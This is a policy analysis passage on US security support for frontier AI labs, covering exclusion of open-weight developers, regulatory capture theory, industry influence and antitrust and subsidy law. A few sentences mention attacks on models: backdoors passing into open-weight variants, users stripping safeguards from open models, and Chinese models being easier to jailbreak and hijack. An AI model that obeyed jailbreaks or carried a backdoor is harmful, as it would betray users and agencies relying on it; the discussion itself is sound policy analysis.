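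### The closed-model criterion

The unpublished US framework for reviewing new models reportedly covers only closed ones. According to Axios, the text states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. But officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open models, the Daily Signal reported, and Xinhua reported that an open model might face review later if it made a leap in capability.

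The framework does not determine who gets security support. The June memorandum on security partnerships calls for willing companies with cutting-edge technology, and an open-weight developer could be one. But an agency that needed a quick eligibility rule might borrow the framework's definition of a covered frontier model, and would then exclude open-weight developers without considering whether they needed help.

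Commentators disagree about whether leaving open models out of the framework helps or harms their developers. Those who think it helps argue that these developers avoid the review and delays like those Anthropic and OpenAI faced in June and July, and can choose their own launch dates. Nolan reports the view that this could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Oktenli adds in the Washington Examiner that compulsory testing would burden smaller developers most.

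The argument that support would harm open-weight developers is that they could lose customers. According to Nolan, some fear that buyers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Nolan also found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Stan reported that the White House left most smaller and open-source developers out of the August preview, although Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights, attended.

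Each argument could be right about different customers. A startup that wants a cheap model to adapt may never ask about federal review, but a bank's compliance department might insist on it.

### What evidence would settle it

Sales figures for banks and startups would help to estimate how much business open-weight developers lose by lacking official approval. Suppose that in the year after August 2026, open models' share of spending on AI models fell from 30% to 22% among banks and from 40% to 38% among startups. If startups ignore official approval, the six-point difference between the two falls is a rough estimate of the share lost among banks for lack of approval. The estimate would be wrong if something else had affected only the banks, such as a warning from their regulator about Chinese software. The figures would therefore need to separate American from Chinese open models.

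Contracts that required federal review would be an earlier sign, since open-weight developers would lose them regardless of the price or quality of their models. It would also matter whether the government turned away an open-weight developer that volunteered a model.

A researcher could measure the burden on closed labs by comparing the time between the end of training and release for open and closed models of similar capability. A delay would be a burden only if it were long enough to affect sales, and a closed lab can use some of that time for its own testing.

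No such figures are public. For now there is better evidence for the burden, because the June and July delays have known dates and named products. The fear of a "government-approved" label is reasonable, but such a label hardly exists yet. The approval effect depends on customers knowing which models the government has reviewed, and since the government doesn't publish a list, they would have to learn this from the labs' own advertising.

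### Three kinds of disadvantage

Even if the government offered security support to everyone, an open-weight developer could lose out because it cannot use the help. A place in a secure data centre does little for a model that is already public. This would not be unfair to the developer, but the government could offer it something more useful, such as a check of its training code.

An open-weight developer could also be barred from help it could use, such as a penetration testing service open only to closed labs. The government would owe the developer a reason, because a rule would exclude it even though it had the same need as its competitors.

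The most serious possibility is that a developer has to stop publishing its models' weights to qualify. Suppose support is worth $50 million a year to a startup, and publishing its weights brings in an extra $30 million a year of business. The startup gains $20 million a year by closing its models. If other companies had been saving $200 million a year by using those models, they lose far more than the startup gains, and the government has spent $50 million a year to cause that loss.

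How tempting the offer is depends on how a developer makes money. Nvidia is a leading American developer of open-weight models, but it mainly sells chips, and free models give people a reason to buy those chips, so it would probably keep publishing its models. A startup such as Reflection AI, which has no chip business, might find the offer harder to refuse.

The criterion is hard to apply to companies like Meta. If "closed" describes a developer's plans, Muse Spark 1.2 would lose its protection as soon as Meta decided to publish it, perhaps months before the release. A better test would be whether the weights are currently secret. Meta would then qualify for help until the release, even after deciding to publish.

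### Whether exclusion is justified

The best argument for excluding open-weight developers is that public money cannot keep weights secret once a developer publishes them. Suppose a state testing team can spend the spring at only one of two developers with equally capable models. One will publish its weights in June, and the other will keep its weights closed for two years. If theft is the only concern, the team should go to the closed lab, because the same work there protects a secret that lasts much longer. Choosing the closed lab for that reason would not be bias against openness.

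Oktenli similarly argues in the Washington Examiner that a federal test of an open-weight model could be obsolete within days but still give users false confidence. Once the weights are public, people fine-tune them, compress them and connect them to tools, creating thousands of variants of the model that was tested. An official statement that an open model was secure would have the same problems.

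Security support has purposes besides secrecy, mainly preventing sabotage. This matters more when a model's weights are published, because a backdoor in the original could pass into many of the variants. Agencies and defence users could be among the victims, since they can run open models on their own computers. Grogan argues that open weights give a government more control than a vendor's service does, because no company can withdraw them. A government that relied on open models for this reason would have a strong interest in keeping them free of tampering.

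MacCarthy similarly argues that whatever justifies safety reviews for closed models also justifies them for open ones. The usual objection is that users can remove an open model's safeguards, sometimes within minutes, but MacCarthy answers that people can get round the safeguards in closed models too. The objection is even weaker against sabotage protection, because criminals want safeguards removed but ordinary users don't want a backdoor in the model they download.

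Another argument for exclusion is that support might encourage dangerous releases. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, considered promoting open weights through subsidies and procurement rules. Its *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* warned that incentives for openness could give amateurs access to models that create new biological or cyber threats. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* counters that a lack of skills, equipment and materials holds back would-be makers of biological or chemical weapons more than a lack of text does.

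Whoever is right about the weapons, this objection applies much more to some kinds of support than to others. Cheap government computing would make it easier to build and publish a powerful model, while a penetration test or a warning about doctored files would hardly affect the decision to publish.

Once a developer has made a model's weights public, it is justified to exclude the developer from services that only keep those weights secret, but hard to justify withholding help with unreleased models, training code or published files. An agency could avoid most of the difficulty by identifying what each service protects and offering it to any developer with something of that kind to protect.

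### The market in late 2026

American open-weight developers compete with closed labs at home and with open models from China, which lead the open-weight market. Developers who want a model they can download and modify increasingly start with Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek, according to *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a brief from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank.

The best Chinese open models are close to the American frontier. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that Zhipu's GLM 5.2, released on 13 June 2026, performed within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds*, even sceptics rated it about level with the best public models of early 2026, a lag of perhaps half a year. Both estimates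 can be right, because a model that is months behind can still score almost as well on tests where most leading models get close to full marks.

The Manhattan Institute attributes the Chinese lead largely to price. Any company with servers can host an open model, so competition among hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. American companies also publish weights, but irregularly, so customers have trouble planning around the next release.

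If security support helped only closed American labs, customers who need to download and modify a model would have a weaker American choice and might turn to a Chinese one. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that the framework's treatment of open models could give Chinese companies a "boost". He was commenting on the exemption of open models from review, but excluding them from security support could have the same result.

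Security may also be where American open-weight developers have the best chance to compete. The Manhattan Institute reports that independent tests have found Chinese models far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones. If an American developer could show that nobody had tampered with its training or its files, a cautious bank would have a reason to choose its model over a cheaper one. Government help with such checks might be worth more to that developer than to a well-known closed lab.

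A ban on Chinese models would probably affect this market more than any security support. Axios reports that US officials have considered several restrictions, including making American companies that host Chinese models liable for breaches. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that such restrictions would mainly hurt American startups and other businesses that build on open models. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

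### The safe-harbour proposal

The Manhattan Institute brief, published in October 2026, proposes a way to get more American open models. The leading labs want an antitrust safe harbour, a law that would let them cooperate on security threats without risking penalties for collusion. Under the proposal, a lab that used the safe harbour would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

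The safe harbour would protect labs that cooperate with their competitors. It would not shield open-weight developers from liability for what people do with their models, or help them with their own security. Among those who work with open models, the companies that build on them would benefit most, because they could count on a regular supply of American models.

A scheme meant to strengthen open American AI could hurt American developers that already release open-weight models. A startup that publishes its own model would have to compete with free models from much richer labs, and it could lose its customers if those models were better.

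The labs also might not accept the trade. One reason they keep even their older models closed is distillation, in which a rival trains a smaller model to imitate a better one. A lab can limit how much a suspicious customer uses its online service, but it cannot limit the use of published weights. The trade would let the labs fight distillation together, but it would require them to publish models that anyone could distil. A lab might accept if those models were well behind its best, but they would then be less likely to win customers back from Qwen and DeepSeek.

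## Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when public policy is steered towards the interest of the regulated industry and away from the public interest, so a charge of capture is partly a claim about how a rule came about. For example, a government might adopt an identically worded rule excluding open-weight developers from a support programme either because its own experts saw little to protect or because closed labs had persuaded officials to exclude a competitor.

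### What counts as capture

The idea of regulatory capture owes most to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not allowed any new trunk line to start since it was created in 1938. The article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but people have linked the two ever since.

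Stigler's approach makes capture too easy to find, because almost any policy benefits somebody. To avoid this, Carpenter and Moss (2014) set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They define capture as a process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Their test requires anyone who alleges capture to give an account of the public interest that is specific enough to be proved wrong, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry's efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

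Few cases pass the test for capture. Carpenter and Moss think the airline board probably comes closest in America, but they question the evidence that the airlines' actions caused the policy. They also discuss an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general. Olney advised a railroad president against seeking to abolish the railroads' regulator, because the railroads could make it useful to themselves. The letter shows only what one interested man expected, though scholars have often quoted it as proof of capture. A similar email from a lab executive would be good evidence of intent, but an investigator would still have to show that policy changed.

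Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, an industry's influence makes a policy worse, but the public is still better off with the policy than without it. Under strong capture, the public would do better to scrap the policy or replace it entirely. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and they object to critics who treat any sign of capture as a reason to abolish a policy.

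Capture is one possible result of lobbying. A lab that spends $10 million lobbying for a grant and fails hasn't captured the officials it lobbied, and neither has a lab that persuades officials to do something the public needs. Labs and officials can also agree without any capture. Both may want government hackers to test the labs' defences because both fear theft, and the policy isn't bad just because the labs benefit.

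Reliance on industry expertise is hard to distinguish from capture. Most people who understand how a frontier lab operates work at one, so an agency that refused to listen to them would probably design useless support. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), accept that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable. Industry advice becomes a problem when it is slanted and officials can't tell.

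Scholars disagree about whether capture has to be deliberate. Carpenter and Moss count it as capture only if an industry knowingly pushes policy away from the public interest. Wei and colleagues also include "cultural capture", in which officials come to share an industry's outlook because they admire its leaders or move in the same social circles. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also describes capture as a process that need not be corrupt. The stricter standard seems right for accusing a particular company, but a government designing a programme should worry about unintended bias too, because it would misdirect money just as deliberate bias would.

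### Applying the test to a security subsidy

Most writing on regulatory capture concerns rules that restrict an industry, whereas government-funded security benefits one. But Stigler counted subsidies among the favours that firms seek from the state, and the test for capture applies to security support without much difficulty.

Suppose Congress votes $100 million to protect the AI models whose theft would most harm the country. Under the agency's first draft, the money would go to a mid-sized developer with weak defences, where it would reduce the expected harm from theft by $500 million. After several meetings with a leading lab, the agency limits the programme to companies with more than $10 billion in revenue. The money goes to the leading lab, where it reduces expected harm by only $300 million.

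An investigator would need a measure of the public interest to show capture. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket, an online magazine, that the statutes Congress has passed are one place to find it. Here the statute refers to harm from theft, and by that measure the final rule gives the public $200 million less protection, which establishes a shift in policy.

The investigator would then have to connect the shift to the lab. Evidence might include a memo in which the lab proposed the revenue limit, or a draft that copied the lab's wording. The shift could also have an innocent explanation, such as the smaller developer having an investor from a hostile state, or the agency learning that the leading lab's next model was more dangerous than it had thought. If officials would have chosen the same limit without the meetings, the lab did not capture the programme, even though it got what it wanted.

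Even if the lab caused the change, this would be weak capture, because the programme still prevents $300 million of expected harm for $100 million. If the money reduced expected harm at the leading lab by only $60 million, the public would have been better off without the programme, and the capture would be strong.

Real cases would be harder to judge. The President's June 2026 memorandum on security partnerships is not a statute and has no eligibility rule, so an investigator would have little to measure a shift against. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* also points out that there is no agreed minimum for how much bias amounts to capture, so one slightly weakened rule might or might not count. Estimating how much protection the public lost would usually be more informative than arguing over whether to call it capture.

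### Research on AI companies' influence

The most detailed study of how AI companies influence American policy is almost three years old. For it, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not contact anyone who then worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

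The table gives the six most common answers. The examples in the last column are inferences about what each would look like in a security programme.

| Channel | Interviews that named it (of 17) | Possible example in security support |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Labs persuade officials that theft by China matters more than sabotage by insiders |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists ask Congress to fund a secure data centre |
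| Influence on academics | 10 | Labs fund the researchers who estimate the cost of a theft |
| Information management | 9 | A lab reports attacks on it but not its own mistakes |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to a famous chief executive |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Labs sponsor events and articles about espionage |

These numbers count the interviews in which experts raised a channel as important. They don't measure how much influence passed through it, and the list may have prompted some answers. Still, the experts' concern had some basis in spending on lobbyists. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them.

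Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US AI policy by early 2024. They worried mainly that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three interviews covered the use of policy to hold back competitors. One expert thought AI companies weren't yet trying to do this because they had not commercialised their products. The leading labs have since done so. Another thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars.

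The study was about regulation, so it is a better guide to the channels than to what labs would ask for. Companies often want less regulation, but a company offered free help wants more of it and would prefer that its competitors get none. Experts also named security as a goal of AI policy in only one interview, compared with 15 for preventing harm.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common kinds were narratives, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and the evasion or contentious interpretation of existing law.

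This is good evidence that the AI industry tries to influence governments in many ways. It is weaker evidence of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, since an article that repeats an industry slogan doesn't show that any policy changed as a result.

### Threat assessments from the labs

An agency deciding how much to spend on the labs' security needs to know who is attacking them and how much harm a successful theft would do. The labs can supply much of this information, but they have an interest in the answer. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a general pattern in which policymakers recognise their own ignorance and turn for help to dominant technology companies, which have their own interests.

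A lab could influence the assessment without lying. It could report every attempted intrusion by a foreign state but say little about an unlocked server that an employee found by chance. Officials would then think the lab needed public help against foreign attacks, when it might mostly need better management.

The government relies less on the labs for information here than in most AI policy, because it has its own intelligence agencies. If a lab says that a Chinese hacking group is targeting it, the NSA may be able to check. The agency will find it much harder to check a lab's claim that the theft of a particular training method would cost the country $20 billion. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, in the Washington Examiner, argues that AI oversight relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. The writer's organisation promotes independent testing bodies, so this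 is not a neutral view, but it fairly describes how outsiders learn about unreleased models.

Government penetration tests would reduce the risk of capture by making the government less dependent on labs for information about their security. A state team that had spent three months inside a lab's network would know a good deal about its weaknesses first-hand.

### An industry-led certifier

Whoever writes a security standard has a lot of influence over which firms can meet it. One of the four approaches Mitch and colleagues compare would leave standard-setting mostly to industry. Developers would set up a certification body with separate committees for standards, compliance and disputes. A developer would register its model, assess its own security and then undergo an outside audit, possibly at its own expense. A committee would review the results, and the body could later suspend or withdraw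 the certificate.

Mitch and colleagues see advantages in this, because standards would reflect how labs actually work and developers might take rules more seriously if they had helped write them. But they expect the standards to be fairly lenient, because joining is voluntary and strict requirements would deter companies. They rate the security this approach would achieve as medium-low.

A private club with lenient standards is not a case of regulatory capture, because it makes no public policy. But its standards would become public policy if a government used the club's certificate to decide who was eligible for support. Leading developers on the standards committee could then influence who received public money.

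They could set the standard too low. Labs with mediocre defences would qualify for scarce services, and officials might wrongly assume that these labs had already fixed the basics.

Labs on the committee could also write requirements that only they could easily meet. Suppose the committee required every certified lab to own the building where it stored its weights. Ownership might improve security a little, but a startup renting a well-guarded room from a cloud company would fail, even if its weights were just as safe. If it appealed, its competitors might also sit on the disputes committee. A requirement to control access to the room, whoever owned it, would serve the same purpose without excluding the startup.

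Large companies can also shape standards simply by taking part in writing them. Experts consulted by Wei and colleagues said that industry has more money and staff for standards work than other groups do, and one suspected some companies of deliberately delaying it. There is no sign that the lab security officers who contributed to the draft SL5 standard slanted it, but before making it an eligibility rule, an agency should ask developers who were not involved to check it for requirements like the one about buildings.

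### Staff who move between labs and agencies

Few people understand both frontier AI and state espionage, so labs and agencies will want to hire the same people. An official who helps design a support programme may hope to work for a lab that benefits from it. The experts consulted by Wei and colleagues disagreed about how serious this "revolving door" already was in 2024, but one thought it could eventually reach the scale seen in the defence industry.

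A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left for a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. In France, the former minister Cédric O co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption under the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company. Neither case meets the strict test for regulatory capture, because having a well-placed contact does not prove that policy changed as a result.

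Companies can also lend staff or pay for them. Technology firms have funded technical advisers in Congress, and one of the experts, a former congressional staffer, thought such expertise made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Whether that is desirable depends on the merits of those proposals.

Lending staff creates an extra problem in security work. If an engineer from one lab joined a state hacking team for a year, the team would gain valuable skills, but it could not send that engineer to test a rival lab without revealing the rival's weaknesses to a competitor. The engineer could safely work on general tools or on the defences of government systems. Officials who move to a lab take similar knowledge with them, so it would be reasonable to ban them for perhaps two years from working for any lab whose defences they had tested. Longer bans would make it harder for the government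 to recruit people.

### The value of a short list

Stigler argued that industries with political power often ask the state for protection from competitors instead of cash because new firms would enter the industry and claim a share of the cash. An industry prefers a subsidy only if it can find an acceptable way to limit who receives it.

An eligibility rule for security support excludes some labs from public funding, and national security is a respectable reason for having one. Suppose a government offers $1 billion a year, divided equally among the labs that qualify. If ten qualify, each gets $100 million. If only the four largest qualify, each gets $150 million from a budget of just $600 million. Those four would do better from a smaller programme with a stricter threshold, so they might lobby harder over the threshold than over the budget.

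They would not necessarily get their way. Stigler also observed that politics often favours small firms when there are many of them. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8%. Frontier AI has far fewer challengers than there were small refineries, but the many businesses that use open models could be useful allies for those challengers.

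One of Wei and colleagues' experts said that companies had tried to raise the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. If a threshold instead determined who received government-funded security, a leading lab would want it set just below its own models and above everyone else's. The companies at the White House's closed-door meeting in August 2026 were well placed to argue about such a threshold, though there is no public evidence that they did.

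### Warnings that suit the labs

In autumn 2026 critics made the more general accusation that the largest American labs were exaggerating the dangers of AI to protect their business. Stokel-Walker (2026) pointed out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the labs' warnings came just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models were eroding their commercial advantage.

In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that leading labs "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Elon Musk agreed within hours, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) attributed these calls to an ulterior motive, "maintaining market dominance", and noted that the same companies were still racing ahead with computing power, new models and preparations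 to sell shares. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, so it has an interest in defending Chinese developers from the charge that their models are dangerous.

Closed labs do face commercial pressure from open-weight models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. But a commercial motive does not make the labs' warning false. The estimate, which comes from a government body, supports the warning as well as the critics' suspicion, because if open models are that close, anyone who downloads one gets most of the hacking ability that worries officials about closed models.

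Some of the warnings come from people with less to gain. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are worried that their companies' unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. Employees may own shares too, but a delayed launch would probably cost them money.

Defenders of the labs add that the labs support some rules that are expensive for them. A lab that slowed its own research, for example, would lose sales to any rival that did not. This is a decent argument, but cost alone doesn't prove good faith, because a firm can profit from a costly rule that hurts its rivals more. A better test is whether the rule would make the lab do anything new. One of Wei and colleagues' experts suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to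 catch up. A lab already at SL3 therefore gives little evidence of good faith by campaigning for a compulsory SL3, but more by campaigning for a compulsory SL4 that it would have to spend heavily to reach.

The industry is also less united than the accusation implies. Su (2026), in *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*, reports on a July letter whose signatories included Microsoft and Meta. These companies have their own commercial reasons for opposing restrictions, such as Nvidia's chip sales. Companies can also complain of capture to block regulation they dislike, which a page on the online forum LessWrong calls *reverse regulatory capture*.

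When a government considers funding AI labs' security, the labs' motives matter most for claims it cannot check. It can judge a published estimate of a model's hacking ability on the evidence, but it should be more careful with a private warning about an unreleased model from a lab that is also asking for money.

### Labs as instruments of the state

The government can also gain influence over a lab, because a lab that depends on it for security may find it hard to refuse its other requests.

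*New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports a similar concern from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works on frontier AI policy at OpenAI. Ball fears that classified testing by intelligence agencies could lead to a future in which "access to frontier models is gated", with serious consequences for civil liberties. He also thought that about 15 people, by his rough estimate, were improvising the government's approach.

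OpenAI would benefit from lighter oversight, so Ball's job is a reason to treat the warning with some caution. However, Ball said the concern would apply whichever party held power. The warning was about model testing, not security support, but some of the same agencies would be involved in both. According to Richmond, Ball argues that the line between regulator and customer can blur inside such large and secretive agencies. The Department of War alone requested $58.5 billion for AI and a related command system for the 2027 financial year.

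Adam Thierer, a free-market analyst, objects to state involvement in AI in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies, and officials had reportedly discussed buying shares in some of them. Thierer argues that co-ownership would require officials to decide which firms deserve support and which technical solutions get developed, which would weaken competition. Government-funded penetration tests don't give the government a share in a company, so the argument applies to them only loosely. It applies much better to a government-owned data centre, because officials would have to decide which labs could use it.

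A data centre would also give the government the most leverage. Suppose a lab keeps its best model in a government building, and the Department of War asks it to drop a restriction on military use. The lab estimates that it would lose customers worth $50 million if it agreed, but that moving the model somewhere equally safe would cost $400 million. It would probably agree, even without being threatened. Anthropic refused a similar request in 2026 and lost its defence work, but it could still protect its models and sell them to other customers.

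A programme could create two opposite dangers at once, capture and state control. Each side gains power over the other when the other has no good substitute for what it provides, whether that is the lab's model or the government's protection. If the military relied on one lab and the lab relied on the military's data centre, each could demand favours from the other at the expense of smaller developers and the public. Support from an agency that neither buys the lab's models nor approves their release would reduce this danger. The NSA does not fit that description well because of its role in the 2026 framework.

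### Safeguards against capture

The most useful safeguard is probably a technical staff that does not depend on the labs. Wei and colleagues recommend building up expertise in government and funding it properly. Independent staff could estimate what a theft would cost, test the labs' claims and spot a requirement written to suit one company. They would need competitive pay, or they would leave for the labs once the government had trained them.

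If staff draft the eligibility rule before they meet any lab and keep that draft on file, an auditor can later compare it with the final version and see what changed. Without the draft, it is very hard to show that the policy changed after those meetings, or to clear a lab of having influenced it.

An agency should also disclose its contacts with labs. Most of Wei and colleagues' experts doubted that transparency would be enough to limit industry's influence, but one cited American laws on lobbying and foreign agents as rules that work because the government enforces them strictly. The agency could promptly publish records that would be useless to a spy, such as a note that a lab met officials on 3 May to discuss the eligibility threshold. It could give records that might help a spy, such as a note that a lab had reported a break-in, only to a cleared auditor.

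Birhane and colleagues draw on campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries. These campaigns have called for the separation of public and private interests and for binding rules on meetings between officials and companies. The meeting rules would be easy to apply to lab security, but full separation would not, because a state team can't test a lab's defences without working closely with the lab.

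Small and open-weight developers should have seats wherever officials or companies draft standards and thresholds. Suppose a standards committee has twelve members: four from leading labs, four from small or open-weight developers, and four independent experts. If a decision needs nine votes, any two groups need at least one vote from the third to pass it. But any group voting together can also block a decision, so the leading labs could stop a strict standard they disliked. The agency could resolve this by making the decision itself if the committee failed to agree within, say, 90 days.

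Small developers may not have anyone to spare for months of meetings, so the government would have to pay for their time or let them comment in writing. A startup might also argue for a low threshold just because it would then qualify, and Carpenter and Moss note that groups other than the dominant firms can capture a policy. The independent experts are there partly to resist this, which they can do only if neither the labs nor the startups pay them.

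## What antitrust and subsidy law say

A lab that doesn't receive security support might go to court. A complaint that the government picked the wrong labs falls under public spending law and, in Europe, subsidy law. A complaint that the chosen labs worked together to shut the lab out falls under antitrust law, also called competition law. Public debate tends to mix up these complaints, but the government can break the law without the labs doing so, and vice versa.

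To compare how legal systems treat a government's choice of labs, suppose it gives five named labs 400 million dollars, euros or pounds each to build secure facilities, and gives nothing to a sixth lab with a similar model.

### American law on favouring firms

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits attempts to monopolise a market and agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It applies to what firms do, not to a government's choice of whom to help as such. In 2004 the Supreme Court rejected a mail-sack maker's antitrust claim against the Postal Service because the Postal Service is part of the federal government, which antitrust law does not bind. The sixth lab's claim would fail for the same reason.

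It could not sue the five labs for lobbying either. In a 1961 case about railroads that had campaigned for laws against the trucking industry, the Court held that firms may ask for government action even when they want it to hurt a competitor. Antitrust law therefore permits most of the lobbying that worries critics of regulatory capture.

The sixth lab would do better to question whether the government had authority to spend the money. The Constitution forbids the government to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and an agency may use an appropriation only for the purpose Congress gave it. The June 2026 memorandum on security partnerships provided no funding, so an agency could not rely on it alone to pay for five secure facilities.

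Congress itself can favour almost any company it likes. In 1979 it guaranteed up to $1.5 billion of loans to a single carmaker, Chrysler. If Congress named the five labs in a spending bill, the sixth could argue that the unequal treatment was unconstitutional. But courts require only a rational basis for this kind of economic distinction, and fear of foreign theft would almost certainly be enough. The sixth lab would have a stronger claim if officials had left it out to punish it for something it said.

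Agencies have less freedom when they buy for the government's own use. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires "full and open competition" for federal contracts, with a few exceptions. The national security exception lets an agency limit the number of firms it asks for bids when disclosing its needs more widely would compromise national security.

Federal procurement rules have long barred agencies from using this exception merely because the work is classified, and an agency that uses it must still invite as many firms as is practicable. If the Department of War wanted to rent space in a guarded data centre, the need for guards and a data centre would hardly be secret, so the department could probably invite every lab with the right clearances, including the sixth. Another exception lets the head of an agency decide that competition would be against the public interest, after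 giving Congress 30 days' notice.

But a grant to protect a lab's own models is not a purchase, and federal law encourages competition for grants but doesn't generally require it. The Department of War can also use "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules. In June and July 2025 it made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

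That leaves administrative law, under which a court can overturn an agency's decision if it was arbitrary. But the Supreme Court held in 1993 that courts normally can't review how an agency divides up a lump sum from Congress. If Congress voted $2 billion "for the security of AI developers" and nothing more, a court might refuse to review how the agency chose among labs. If Congress wrote that the money should go where a theft would do most harm, the sixth lab could argue that the agency had ignored that test. An eligibility rule in the statute would therefore give rejected labs a stronger basis for challenging the decision.

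### State aid in the European Union

EU law starts from the opposite presumption. Article 107 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits most state aid, because member countries that share a single market could otherwise undercut each other by subsidising their own companies. A measure counts as aid only if it meets every one of these conditions:

- **State resources.** The money comes from a member state. A grant from the French budget qualifies, but money that the European Commission distributes directly from the EU budget does not.
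- **Economic activity.** The recipients sell goods or services. Commercial labs do, while a university doing basic research may not.
- **Advantage.** The recipients get something they could not have got on normal market terms. A grant is an advantage, but a secure building that the state rents out at the market price is not.
- **Selectivity.** The measure favours certain firms or certain kinds of production.
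- **Effect on competition and trade.** The measure threatens to distort competition and affects trade between member states. The Commission does not have to prove that any harm has happened.

If France paid the five labs, the grants would meet all of these conditions. Published research or a free security standard would probably not meet the selectivity condition, since any developer could use it.

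A government might reply that catching foreign spies is its own job and gives the labs no advantage. The Commission accepts a version of this argument for airports. Its aviation guidelines treat policing, customs and protection against attacks on aircraft as public tasks, so a state can normally pay for them without giving aid. However, the payment must not exceed the cost, and the state must not pay at some airports for what other airports have to buy themselves. By analogy, France could perhaps offer counter-espionage help to every lab facing a similar threat. The argument would not work for five buildings that the labs would otherwise have had to pay for, particularly if the sixth lab was paying for its own.

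France would have to notify the Commission of the grants and wait for approval before paying them. If it paid without approval, the five labs could have to return the money with compound interest, even though the government made the mistake. At 4% a year, a lab that had held €400 million for three years would owe about €450 million.

Two of the purposes for which the Commission can approve aid might fit here. One is an "important project of common European interest", usually a joint project by several countries. In 2023 the Commission approved up to €1.2 billion from seven countries for 19 companies developing cloud computing. The other is aid that develops an economic activity without harming trade too much. On that basis, the Commission allowed Germany in 2024 to give €5 billion to one company, ESMC, for a chip factory in Dresden. It counted small firms' access to the factory's production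 in the plan's favour. The five labs might win approval more easily if the sixth could rent space in what they built.

Article 346 of the same treaty contains a security exception that lets a member state take measures it considers necessary for its essential security interests, if they concern the production of, or trade in, arms, munitions and war material. These measures must not harm competition in products that are not specifically military. Courts read the exception strictly, and a general-purpose model that millions of customers use for everyday tasks is hard to call war material, though a model built only for an army might qualify. The article also lets a state withhold information whose disclosure would damage its security, so France could ask for approval without giving the Commission sensitive details such as a lab's floor plans.

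EU regulators could also review American support. Under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, in force since 2023, the European Commission can investigate non-EU subsidies that distort the European market. Companies involved in a large merger or public tender may have to disclose what they have received from foreign governments, including services. An American lab that had taken $400 million from the US government might have to report it before buying a big European company. There is no sign yet that the Commission has examined security support under the regulation.

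### The British rules

Britain replaced the EU rules with the Subsidy Control Act 2022. The Act's definition of a subsidy is similar to the EU's and includes services as well as cash, so a free test by a state hacking team could count. The main difference is that a British authority judges its own subsidy. It has to satisfy itself that the subsidy meets seven principles, including that it pursues a specific policy aim, is proportionate, and changes what the recipient does. It also has to minimise harm to competition.

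The proportionality principle might help the sixth lab. Spending £2 billion on five private facilities would be hard to defend if the government could have got the same protection for less by building one shared facility.

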